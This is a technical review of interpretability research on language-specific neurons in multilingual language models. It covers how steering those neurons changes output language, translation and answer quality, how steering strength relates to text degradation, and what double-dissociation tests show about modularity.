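BLOOM's documentation lists no German or Japanese in its training data, but with steering, BLOOM-1.7B still wrote in German 86% of the time and in Japanese 97% of the time. Kojima and colleagues suggest that the training data included some text in these languages by accident.

Their samples are less impressive. The German samples are strings of German-looking words, some invented, that never form a sensible sentence. The Japanese samples string together particles and broken characters. The language classifier still accepts such text. BLOOM's steered French reads far better, and French was a large part of its training data. One Spanish sample from XGLM-564M is a list of South American countries, several repeated, but this small model also produces a good deal of nonsense without steering.

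The researchers tried to measure quality by computing the BLEU score of each text the classifier accepted against all their sample texts in that language. Free text has no correct version to compare with, so a text scores well for using common phrases, whether or not it makes sense. The score still drops when the quality of the text collapses.

Fixing too many units causes that collapse. In XGLM-564M, fixing more Spanish units generally produces more Spanish, up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 units at each end of the ranking. Beyond that, quality falls, and eventually the text is so broken that the classifier no longer labels it as Spanish. The other models and languages show the same tendency.

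Changing enough language-specific neurons can ruin text too. In XGLM-564M, the damage starts somewhere between 0.9% and 9% of all units. The always-active French set in Qwen2.5-0.5B falls within this range, at about 5% of that model's feed-forward neurons, though the two studies count different components. The XGLM-564M result doesn't rule out specificity as an explanation, because a larger set also includes units that are less specific to Spanish.

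### Whether the meaning survives translation

Translation can show whether a steered model preserves meaning, because its output can be compared with a reference translation. Kojima and colleagues asked the model to translate into "a target language" without naming it, so that the steering would determine the language. Each row covers 100 sentences from FLORES-200.

| Model and target language | Output in that language: before → after | BLEU: before → after |
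|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M, German | 0% → 38% | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| BLOOM-1.7B, German | 0% → 56% | 1.3 → 1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, German | 0% → 66% | 2.6 → 17.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, French | 1% → 58% | 4.1 → 21.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, Japanese | 0% → 58% | 0.3 → 10.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, German | 0% → 22% | 1.5 → 8.8 |

XGLM and BLOOM switched language most readily in free text, but they failed at translation. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch", and BLOOM wrote something unrelated or repeated the English sentence. Both are small models that probably had little ability to translate in this format, so steering could not make them do it. Llama 2 switched less reliably, but when it did, it usually produced a translation.

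The researchers then named the language in the prompt, which made steering unnecessary and showed how much it lowers the score. Without steering, Llama 2 7B wrote German 96% of the time and scored 32.8 BLEU. With the German units fixed, it wrote German 99% of the time but scored only 24.4. For Japanese, the score fell from 24.3 to 19.7, while the output stayed in Japanese at least 99% of the time. Steering therefore lowered the German score by about a quarter and the Japanese score by about a fifth, and none of the drop came from writing in the wrong language. BLEU doesn't separate lost meaning from different wording, so how much each contributed is unknown.

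The same loss of quality seems to occur when the prompt doesn't specify the language. If 66% of the outputs are German of the quality that steering allows (24.4 BLEU) and the rest score 2.6, the average would be about 17.0, close to the actual 17.7. This calculation is rough, because BLEU for a set of sentences isn't the average of their individual scores. Still, it suggests that steering changes the language of most translations but leaves them somewhat worse than those produced by a plain instruction.

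When a prompt asks for one language, fixing the neurons of another usually doesn't override the request. When the prompt asked for German, fixing the Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese neurons produced their language at most 3% of the time. The one exception was when the prompt asked for Japanese, where fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time. The two languages share many characters, and they may also share neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* classes 93% of the Chinese-associated neurons as belonging to several languages, most often to Chinese and Japanese together.

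### Chat models that already know which language to use

Most people use chat models and can say which language they want. Xie and colleagues tested steering under these conditions in 2025, with four chat models, six languages and two tasks: answering 400 general questions and summarising 888 news articles. They report that steering reduced wrong-language output by an average of 0.83% and improved ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, by 0.1%.

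A plain average over the 48 combinations in their results gives a larger reduction, about 2.5 percentage points, but BLOOMZ in Japanese accounts for about 70% of it. Wrong-language output fell in 29 combinations, rose in 13 and stayed the same in six. The table shows the variation.

| Model, task and language | Wrong language: before → after | ROUGE-L: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, questions, Japanese | 72% → 25% | 2 → 5 |
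| Llama 2 7B, questions, Chinese | 43% → 30% | 13 → 15 |
| Llama 3 8B, questions, Chinese | 14% → 7% | 19 → 21 |
| Llama 2 13B, summaries, Chinese | 18% → 31% | 18 → 16 |
| BLOOMZ, summaries, Indonesian | 13% → 34% | 19 → 14 |

In the last two rows, steering towards a language made the model use that language *less*, which Xie and colleagues don't explain. They did find that steering with more neurons helped one model and hurt another. Going from 50 to 1,000 neurons at each end of the ranking cut BLOOMZ's wrong-language rate for Japanese summaries from 85% to 49%, but raised Llama 2 13B's rate for Chinese summaries from 18% to 29%.

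The rule for selecting neurons doesn't explain the weak average result. Xie and colleagues chose average precision after comparing it with LAPE on summaries from Llama 2 7B. Average precision corrected the language of 1.6% of the Japanese summaries, compared with 0.1% for LAPE.

The researchers also checked the content of each answer with BLEURT, which scores similarity of meaning across languages. When they steered Llama 3 8B on Japanese questions, 84% of the answers stayed in the same language, but 19% of the answers moved closer to the reference and 18% moved further away. Steering thus changed the content of more than a third of the answers without improving them overall.

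Xie and colleagues conclude that language neurons also affect content. That may be right, but almost any disturbance of similar size might have changed the content too. The models always picked the most probable token, so changing one early word can change the rest of an answer. The study had no random control to rule out this explanation.

### Question answering: one negative and one positive result

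In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked whether steering could help a model apply what it learned in English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of a task, then tested them in another language with that language's neurons fixed at their mean or 90th-percentile activation. They selected neurons by LAPE or by their own rule, which counts how often a neuron exceeds the 90th percentile of its activations. The two rules gave largely different sets of neurons.

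On XNLI, a three-way judgement about pairs of statements, no setting gained as much as one point, and some lost a lot. For example, fixing Mistral Nemo's Hindi LAPE neurons at the 90th percentile lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 66.9%. Training only the language neurons didn't help either, and gave about the same results as training random ones.

On XQuAD, the model has to copy the answer to a question out of a passage. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference. F1, in brackets below, also gives credit for partial overlap.

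| Model, selection rule and language | No steering | Fixed at the mean | Fixed at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, LAPE, Chinese | 56 (77.5) | 10 (62.8) | 3 (56.1) |
| Llama 3.1, percentile rule, Chinese | 56 (77.5) | 61 (80.7) | 56 (78.8) |
| Llama 3.1, LAPE, Hindi | 38 (64.1) | 40 (65.5) | 36 (65.4) |
| Mistral Nemo, LAPE, Chinese | 47 (74.9) | 24 (74.0) | 0 (61.6) |
| Mistral Nemo, LAPE, Vietnamese | 39 (74.6) | 42 (76.8) | 40 (75.0) |

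The Chinese results matter because they show that amplifying a language's own neurons can damage output in that language. The passage, the question and the neurons were all Chinese (self-intervention), whereas Rahmanisa and colleagues found their clear losses on reasoning tests under cross-intervention.

Much of that damage may be to the form of the answer. When the researchers fixed Mistral Nemo's Chinese neurons at the mean, exact match halved but F1 hardly changed, so the outputs must still have contained most of the right words, with some added or missing. At the 90th percentile, exact match fell to zero but F1 was still 61.6. Mondal and colleagues argue instead that the neurons serve several purposes, so overwriting them removes information the task needs. The larger falls in F1 suggest that this happens too.

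Gurgurov and colleagues used the same two model families and got mostly positive results. They added to activations instead of replacing them, and tested translation, XQuAD, XNLI and a multiple-choice reading test. For most language pairs, scores stayed about the same or improved modestly, and the largest improvements were 10–20%. Activating the neurons of the language in use typically helped.

Gurgurov and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from those of Mondal and colleagues: they tested more languages, addition preserves more of the context than replacement, and they did not train their models on the task. The lack of training may matter most. A model without it often fails to answer in the requested form, so steering that makes valid answers more common would raise its score. The models of Mondal and colleagues had already learned the form, so steering could only make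 them lose it. This would also help explain why Hindi and Urdu scores rose when Gurgurov and colleagues activated the neurons of almost any language, although they suggest the cause is neurons with several functions. Adding activations in the trained models, and counting invalid answers separately, would show which explanation is right.

### Making a model answer in another language

In the tests so far, steering mostly reinforced the prompt or supplied something it left out. Gurgurov and colleagues also tested steering that conflicted with the prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in each of 21 languages and steered it to answer in a different one. The table gives success rates for their largest neuron sets, which they chose by taking the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores and then filtering for activity.

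| Method | Target neurons raised | Target raised and source switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average activation | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace with the average activation | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the difference from other languages' averages | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Addition scores more than 10 points higher than replacement. Switching off the source language's neurons also helps, but it doesn't control which language the model switches to. When the researchers switched off the English neurons on English questions, a few answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian.

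Success here means only that a classifier recognised the target language, and Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that fluency needs more study. Their examples read well. When the model is asked in French for its name, with Korean neurons amplified, it says in Korean that it is called Kim Min-su. When it is asked in Russian where it is from, with German neurons amplified, it says in German that it comes from Germany. We can't call these answers errors, because neither question has a correct answer, but their content seems to have changed to match the language.

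*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from January 2026, measures content as well as language. It uses the 70 everyday questions in 32 languages, so each target language has 2,240 test cases. A classifier checks the language of each answer, and the model Qwen3-8B rates its relevance: 0 for unrelated text or gibberish, 1 for a partial answer and 2 for a relevant, coherent one. If L is the share of answers in the target language and R is the average relevance as a share of the maximum, the combined score is

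S = 2LR / (L + R)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percent. "Mean difference" does not select any neurons. It subtracts the average for the source language from the average for the target language and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream.

| Method | Average | German | Danish | Swahili | Tibetan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
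| LAPE neurons | 80.1 | 96.5 | 53.7 | 52.7 | 7.6 |
| Mean difference | 84.5 | 95.4 | 90.1 | 49.8 | 8.5 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 70.6 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 33.5 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 79.6 | 38.2 |

The German result, a score (S) of 96.5%, is some of the best evidence that targeted steering can leave a text intact. Since neither the share of answers in German (L) nor their average relevance (R) can exceed 1, both must be at least S / (2 − S). At least 93% of the answers were therefore in German, and their average relevance was at least 93% of the maximum. LAPE steering scores above 90% in 13 of the 32 languages, including Hindi, Indonesian and Chinese. However, the relevance rating combines coherence with meaning, so text with clumsy grammar could still get full marks.

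LAPE steering does badly in languages the model has probably seen little of, such as Tibetan, Maltese, Georgian and Kazakh. Danish differs because adding a mean difference works well there. Danish and Swedish share most of their LAPE neurons in the base version of this model, so raising the Danish neurons might produce Swedish or Norwegian. Rahmanisa and colleagues similarly found that Malay neurons produced Indonesian.

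Steering's lead over plain instructions on the benchmark is less convincing. When the target is English, both kinds of instruction score 7.1. A model that answered in English only when the question was in English would score about 6, so "Respond in English" had almost no effect on the other 31 languages. That is strange for a chat model, and a better-worded prompt would probably do much better. The steering scores also come from the best settings the researchers found for each method. Even so, the English instruction beats LAPE steering in seven languages, most of which have little training data.

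### When steering helps and when it harms

Steering is most useful when a model can write a language well but responds in another. This can happen because the prompt leaves the language open or because the model doesn't follow the instruction, as often happened with BLOOMZ in Japanese. Steering helps with older or poorly tuned models because it needs no further training and because the gain from using the right language can outweigh a small loss in quality.

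Targeted steering helps much less when naming the language already works. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, Llama 3 8B without steering used the wrong language 0% to 14% of the time, and 3% or less in most combinations. The translation results from Llama 2 7B suggest that steering can then do harm without any benefit. Whether it does harm depends on the method and the task. Adding to activations seems safer than setting them to fixed values, and disturbance matters less when answers are judged loosely than when they must match a reference exactly.

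More steering is unlikely to help with a language the model has barely learned. The output may have the right words or characters but no meaning, and a language classifier will still count it as a success.

None of these steering tests amplifies random or always-active neurons for comparison. They can therefore show that amplifying a LAPE set leaves German answers intact, but not that the neurons' language specificity is the reason. *CLaS-Bench* would suit this comparison because it already has the questions and scores relevance separately from language.

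## Experiments that vary the size and direction of the push

Rahmanisa and colleagues changed many more neurons when they amplified always-active neurons than when they amplified the neurons selected by LAPE, so the push was probably much larger too. Other researchers add a vector to the residual stream and choose its length and direction separately, so they can make a random vector exactly as long as a meaningful one.

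### From neurons to directions

The neurons that we amplify in one layer together change the residual stream by a single vector, and later layers receive only the sum. Adding that vector by hand would have the same effect on them. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, measures the size of such a change relative to the stream's own length:

ρ = |h′ − h| / |h|

Here h is the stream before the change and h′ is the stream after it. A push of length 20 on a stream of length 100 has ρ = 0.2.

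A steering vector usually stays the same at every token, whereas the push from a set of gated neurons varies with the input. Researchers often add a vector to only one layer, while most neuron sets span many layers. Adding a vector also leaves the neurons' own variation in place, while holding their gates fixed does not.

Small pushes can add up over layers. If each of 24 layers adds a push with ρ = 0.05 and the stream's length stays the same, the pushes total about a quarter of that length when their directions are unrelated, and 1.2 times that length when they all point the same way.

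### Random and meaningful directions

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) altered the residual stream early in GPT-2 Small and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. Moving the stream towards its value on another real text changed the predictions sooner than moving it towards a random vector. But both moves also subtracted part of the current activation, which distorted the comparison.

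In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added directions without that subtraction. They pushed the stream in the sixth layer by up to 101 units. For comparison, two real activations there are about 82 units apart on average. The table ranks the directions by their average effect over 2 million tokens. "Synthetic" activations are random vectors with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones.

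| Direction of the push | Effect at equal length |
|---|---|
| Fully random, with every direction equally likely | smallest |
| Difference between two synthetic activations | larger |
| Difference between two other real activations | about the same as for synthetic ones |
| From the current activation towards another real one | largest |

Fully random pushes do less harm than meaningful ones, but realistic random pushes do about as much harm as mixtures of real features. These results are averages, and the pattern was less clear for individual texts. Heimersheim has since added a note to the first report saying he is less confident in its result on directions.

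The same distinction largely resolved a puzzle about sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of features and then rebuild it. The rebuilt activation is slightly wrong, and this error changes GPT-2's predictions much more than a fully random error of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this, but found that realistic random errors generally had a similar effect, although this varied a lot between layers. Pushing along a single autoencoder feature also had more effect than a fully random push, but sometimes less than a realistic random one.

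Fully random vectors probably have mild effects because much of their length lies in directions that the model barely uses. If only k of the stream's d dimensions affected the predictions, about √(k/d) of a random push's length would lie in them. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so if only 192 of them mattered, about half of a random push's length would affect the predictions.

Randomly chosen neurons should behave differently from random vectors. Training has shaped every neuron's output vector, so the sum of many such vectors probably lies more in the directions that the model uses than a random vector does. A test with random vectors therefore can't substitute for the missing random-neuron control.

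### How large a push the model absorbs

Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 Small's predictions barely changed until they had rotated the activation by about 40°. A rotation of that size moves the activation by 2 sin 20° ≈ 0.68 times its length, so even some long pushes had little effect.

This tolerance existed around activations from real text but not around random ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from autoencoder features also lack it. Activations that a push has made unnatural may lack it as well, though this is a conjecture. If they do, amplifying neurons in many layers could be especially harmful, because the first pushes would remove the model's tolerance for later ones.

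Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found similar tolerance in Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They moved the residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, jumped, and then hardly changed again. When the two prompts had similar meanings, the output changed gradually.

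The jumps became sharper with model size and with training, and untrained models had none. Between one prompt and the other, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign, but the output typically jumped only once. The number of neurons that switch on or off therefore doesn't reliably indicate how abruptly the output changes. However, these gates moved between two combinations that real text produces, whereas amplification can force combinations that never occur naturally.

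Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, so the results may not apply to the Gemma 2 models that Rahmanisa and colleagues tested. Rahmanisa and colleagues also found that amplification raised perplexity more in smaller models, and suggest that language neurons are more localised in those models. Smaller models might also be more easily disrupted by any push.

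*Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, a 2025 study of GPT-2 Large, traces the model's tolerance of small pushes to its feed-forward blocks. The tolerance disappeared when the researchers froze the output of those blocks, while freezing attention had little effect. Each layer after the push makes the flat stretches flatter and the jump steeper. The model should therefore absorb small pushes best in early layers, but a push too large to be absorbed there should change the output more abruptly than it would in a later layer.

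### Random vectors as a control for steering

Recent steering studies often also test a random vector of the same length as the targeted one. Srivastav did this when switching between English and Chinese, and *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) did it when steering Gemma 2 9B to use analogies.

| Measure | No steering | Targeted vector | Random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Chinese characters, English to Chinese | almost 0% | 99.4% | 2.7% |
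| Share of Chinese characters, Chinese to English | 89.0% | 0.1% | 86.6% |
| Combined score for analogies | about 3.22 | 3.94 | about 3.22 |

The language results come from Qwen3.5-2B. In the analogy test, the targeted vector raised the score, but random vectors left it unchanged even at twice the strength.

In experiments on whether models notice an inserted vector, random vectors also had less effect than concept vectors. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, whereas the main comparison of concepts used strength 2. Even then, it noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials. *Latent Introspection* (2026) asked a model whether it detected an inserted concept. In the condition where random noise had the most effect, the noise raised the probability of "yes"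 by 10.9 percentage points, compared with 45.1 for real concepts. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models reported random vectors no more often than they gave false alarms without any vector. These experiments measure what the model reports, so they are only indirect evidence about text quality.

Most of these controls use fully random vectors, the kind that had the mildest effect in the GPT-2 experiments. They show that a large push alone isn't enough to produce Chinese or analogies, but they may exaggerate how harmless a random push is. A random vector that varies the way real activations do would be a harder test.

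Srivastav found that even fully random vectors made some of the larger Qwen models drift substantially towards English. Along with answer length, such drift might also explain why Qwen2.5-0.5B shifted towards English whether its always-active English neurons were raised or lowered.

Pushes of equal length along two meaningful directions can also have different effects. Srivastav compared a mean-difference vector with a language direction found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The principal component direction made Qwen3.5-2B switch from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the mean-difference vector at the same push length.

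*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how a single steering vector's effect on behaviour curves as the vector changes slightly in each direction. In the "sharp" directions, tiny changes cause large and erratic effects. These directions hold only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, or about 10% to 22% of its length. Steering along them alone moved behaviour the wrong way in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition. A small part of a push can thus cause much of the harm, and two pushes of equal length may contain very different amounts of that harmful part.

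### How quality falls as strength rises

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate talk to personality traits. They added a vector in the 15th layer at strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. As the strength increased, the target behaviour became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence fell steadily and approached zero at the highest strengths.

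Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with an ordinary prompt. The steering average covers all trials, including those with very strong pushes that ruin the text, so a user who chose a good strength would get more coherent output than this average. The strengths are also multiples of each behaviour's own vector, so a strength of 5 may be a larger push for one behaviour than for another.

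*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model between calm and stormy prose in 28 layers, at eight strengths from ρ = 0.05 to 0.5, measured relative to the residual stream. Steering middle layers at moderate to high strengths changed the style most, but the text became less coherent at the higher strengths. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), which steers models away from toxic text, perplexity stayed near normal up to a strength of about 0.4 on the study's own scale, then rose sharply, especially for pushes in early and middle layers. This fits the idea that small pushes in early layers do little harm, while large ones abruptly degrade the output.

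No single value of ρ marks the limit. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) found that steering with autoencoder features often requires a vector at least as long as the activation, so ρ may have to be at least 1 for the target concept to appear.

Part of the damage may come from making the stream longer. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that steering effects level off as strength grows, while perplexity and repetition get sharply worse. Its measures to protect fluency, which include rescaling the stream to its original length after each push, together improved the text without weakening the steering. Because each layer normalises its input, rescaling hardly changes the input the next layer uses, but it does give later layers' contributions more weight relative to the push.

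### Keeping activations within their normal range

Another common explanation is that text breaks down when a push takes activations outside their normal range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds this assumption into a mathematical model of steering. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* provides some evidence for it. The researchers trained a second model on normal activations and used it to move steered activations back towards normal. This made Llama 8B's text more fluent for the same amount of the target concept.

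Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use the normal range to choose the strength at every token. They collect activations from prompts that show the desired behaviour, then measure how far an activation x lies from that group with the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the group's average and Σ describes how its activations vary. In one dimension, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. A push of 10 therefore adds 2 to d in a direction where the standard deviation is 5, but 20 where it is 0.5. The method uses the greatest push strength that keeps the activation within the distance that covers 95% of the group. If no strength does that, it uses the one that brings the activation closest to the group's average.

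The researchers tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In all of them, the method had a higher average steering score over seven tests than fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5. For Gemma 2 2B, for example, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.39 and 0.43. They also report that the text stayed coherent. However, two fixed strengths are a weak comparison, since a strength tuned for each task might do as well. The method also skips layers where the vector doesn't separate the two behaviours well, which may account for some of the gain.

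Leaving the normal range can't fully explain the damage. Fully random vectors point largely in directions where real activations hardly vary, so they are the most abnormal pushes by Mahalanobis distance, yet Lee and Heimersheim found that they disturb predictions least. Vogels and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by first reducing the activations to the directions with the most variation. An abnormal value probably does harm only when it lies in a direction that later layers use.

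### When language steering goes too far

Srivastav tested language steering in seven models from four families, at strengths up to 30 times the average gap between the languages. Srivastav also gave 200 easy science questions in English to Qwen3.5-2B and steered it to reason in Chinese, to see whether the models could still do a task.

| Condition | Correct answers | Answers in a valid form | Reasoning in Chinese |
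|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 85.5% | 99% | 70.5% |
| Moderate steering | 80.5% | 87% | 98% |
| Strong steering | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With moderate steering, 92.5% of the valid answers were correct, so almost all of the loss came from answers in the wrong form. Strong steering left the model unable to answer, although its output would have scored perfectly on a test that only checked for Chinese. The experiment didn't include an equally strong random vector, so it can't show whether the harm came from the size of the push or from pushing too far towards Chinese.

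Even when steering switches the language, it may not preserve the content. Srivastav selected 18 responses that had switched from Chinese to English without much repetition. A judge model rated 13 of them as keeping the facts of the unsteered response.

Srivastav tested 20 combinations of model and direction across the full depth of the network, and in all of them, strong enough steering caused failures in late layers. The text became more repetitive, typically when the push was applied in the last quarter of the layers. This seems to conflict with the toxicity study, where early and middle layers were the most fragile. The units could explain the conflict, because the same multiple of the language gap can be a larger push relative to the stream in one layer than in another. Comparing layers at equal ρ would show whether they do.

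### The missing neuron experiment

None of these studies amplifies language-specific, always-active and random neurons with pushes of equal length. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* comes closest with its matched random control, but it does not match the length of the combined push and includes no always-active set.

A better experiment could start with French translation in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the collapse was clear.

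1. Count the LAPE neurons in each layer. Draw the same number of always-active neurons from that layer, leaving out any that are also LAPE neurons, and the same number of random ones. Layers differ a lot. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of gates above zero ranges from 16% to 48%, according to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, so always-active neurons may be concentrated in certain layers.
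2. Repeat each draw 20 times. If one set in five were harmful, as a rough estimate from the deactivation results suggested for one small model, three draws would miss the problem 51% of the time and 20 draws only about 1% of the time.
3. Instead of fixing each gate, add an amount δᵢ to it, the gap between its highest average on any French sentence and its average over all text.
4. Multiply all the δᵢ in a layer by a common factor s that gives the combined push the chosen length at each token:

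s = ρ|h| / |δ₁u₁v₁ + δ₂u₂v₂ + …|

5. Test six strengths, such as ρ = 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in each layer.

The relative scale matters for comparing models because the same gate value can be typical in one and unusual in another. French LAPE neurons have an average gate of 0.65 on French text in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.88 in Qwen3-4B, so raising neurons to their French average is a quite different intervention in each model. The factor s needs an upper limit because it becomes very large when the neurons' contributions nearly cancel. The researchers should also record the total change to the stream after the last layer, since pushes of equal length in each layer may reinforce one another for one set of neurons and cancel for another.

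The same experiment should include two kinds of random vector, one fully random and one that varies as real activations do. If randomly chosen neurons and always-active neurons both did more harm than these vectors, the harm would more likely come from the directions in which trained neurons write than from some neurons being always active.

To separate the effect of the number of neurons from that of the length of the push, the researchers could then compare the full always-active French set with the same number of random neurons, at the same lengths as before. This comparison can't include LAPE neurons, because a LAPE set that large would have to include neurons that are much less language-specific.

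BLEU alone would be a poor measure of the results. The share of output in French would show whether the steering worked, and a count of repeated phrases would detect the most obvious collapse in quality. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how well the unsteered model predicts the steered text. This is a useful check, but it should be used with the repetition count because repetitive text is also easy to predict.

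The experiments use one LAPE set and 20 draws each of the always-active neurons, the random neurons and each of the two kinds of vector. Testing them all at six strengths requires 486 translation runs, and comparing larger sets adds 126. These 612 runs take a modest amount of computing for a model with half a billion parameters.

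## What the results say about locality and modularity

Saying that a model has "French neurons" can mean that French is local, so that it depends on a small, identifiable set of components, or that it is modular, so that we can change the components it depends on without disturbing anything else. French would be local but not modular if the same 200 neurons were essential to both French and Spanish, and modular but not local if it took up half of the model and nothing else used that half.

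### What would show each

Locality requires that shifting a small set of neurons affects French strongly, while a shift of the same length to a random set of the same size does not. The matched control in Llama-3.1-8B comes close to this standard, because shifting language-specific neurons more than tripled perplexity, while shifting random ones raised it by about 1%.

Modularity is harder to show. If switching off French neurons harms French but not English, French may just be more fragile because the model learned it less well. Researchers who study brain damage address this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which changing neuron set A harms only function A and changing set B harms only function B. Fragility can't explain that result, since the more fragile function would be harmed both times.

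But a double dissociation is weaker evidence for modules when researchers pick the most extreme neurons for each function. Suppose a graded model has 1,000 neurons, each of which supports French with weight w and Spanish with weight 1 − w, where w is spread evenly from 0 to 1. This model has no modules. A modular model of the same size might have 500 neurons that support only French and 500 that support only Spanish. The table shows how much support each language loses in each model when we remove the neurons with the highest French weights first.

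| Neurons removed | Graded: French | Graded: Spanish | Modular: French | Modular: Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.01% | 2% | 0% |
| 10% | 19% | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| 25% | 44% | 6% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 100% | 0% |

The two models are almost impossible to distinguish by removing 1% of neurons, the share that LAPE keeps. Distinguishing them requires much larger removals. Tang and colleagues raised the share of neurons they selected in Llama 2 from 0 to 10% and switched off the French ones. Perplexity rose sharply on French and much less on other languages, except Spanish. Both kinds of model would produce this pattern, although the Spanish exception suggests some sharing between French and Spanish.

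### Three readings of the evidence

Models may handle each language with separable parts. The best argument for this is how precise some effects are. Amplifying Tamil LAPE neurons shifted nearly every answer towards Tamil in three models, while amplifying a much larger number of always-active neurons shifted at most a fifth of answers. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, switching off Chinese neurons lowered the scores of Chinese answers by 1.84 points out of 10 and those of Vietnamese answers by only 0.06.

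Alternatively, all neurons might belong to one shared system in which some favour certain languages more than others do. Damage that spreads between languages supports this view. Le and Li's Vietnamese neurons also mattered for English, and Wang and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed in all ten languages without the neurons that were active in all of them.

On a more sceptical reading, the pattern largely reflects how researchers selected and sized the sets. A rule that searches hundreds of thousands of neurons for those that activate most unevenly across languages will always find some. Tang and colleagues compared several rules in Llama 2 7B, each with a budget of 1% of the neurons or parameters. With LAPE, the damage was mostly confined to one language at a time. Selecting by average activation instead of activation probability caused damage across languages, and the other rules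 showed no clear language pattern. Even if only LAPE found the right neurons, a researcher who had tried only one of the other rules might have concluded that language isn't modular at all.

These readings can be combined. A selection rule can exaggerate a difference that is real but gradual.

### A double dissociation test in Llama 2

The GPT-4 scores for answer quality that Tang and colleagues collected allow a direct test. Each number below is the drop in score for answers in the column's language after switching off the neurons of the row's language.

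| Switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

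Switching off random neurons changed scores by up to 0.26, so we can treat any smaller drop as no harm. By that standard, only one of the 15 language pairs, Vietnamese and Japanese, shows a strict double dissociation. In the other 14, switching off at least one language's neurons harms the other language.

Under a looser test, a pair passes if each set harms its own language more than it harms the other language. Eleven of the 15 pairs pass. The four that fail are French with Spanish, Chinese with Japanese, and Vietnamese with both French and Spanish, all by margins of 0.12 or less. Starting scores also matter, because a language that starts low can fall less on a scale with a minimum of 1. If we measure each drop as a share of the distance from the starting score to 1, 14 pairs pass.

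The specificity is therefore real but far from complete, which best fits the graded reading. The perplexity results from the same researchers look more specific, with little damage outside the target language, perhaps because errors can't build up as they do in a long answer.

### Where the neurons sit

Language-specific neurons cluster at the two ends of the network. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the second of 80 layers contains about 7,000 of the roughly 23,000 LAPE neurons, or about a quarter of that layer's neurons. Layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. Kojima and colleagues found the same clustering in XGLM, BLOOM and smaller Llama 2 models, even though they selected neurons by average precision. Neurons that ranked around the median for a language were mostly in the middle layers.

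To explain this, Tang and colleagues gave the model the same questions in several languages and compared its sentence vectors at each layer. The similarity between the vectors rose quickly over the early layers, peaked and then fell, which is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the neuron counts. The researchers infer that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last layers convert the result back into words.

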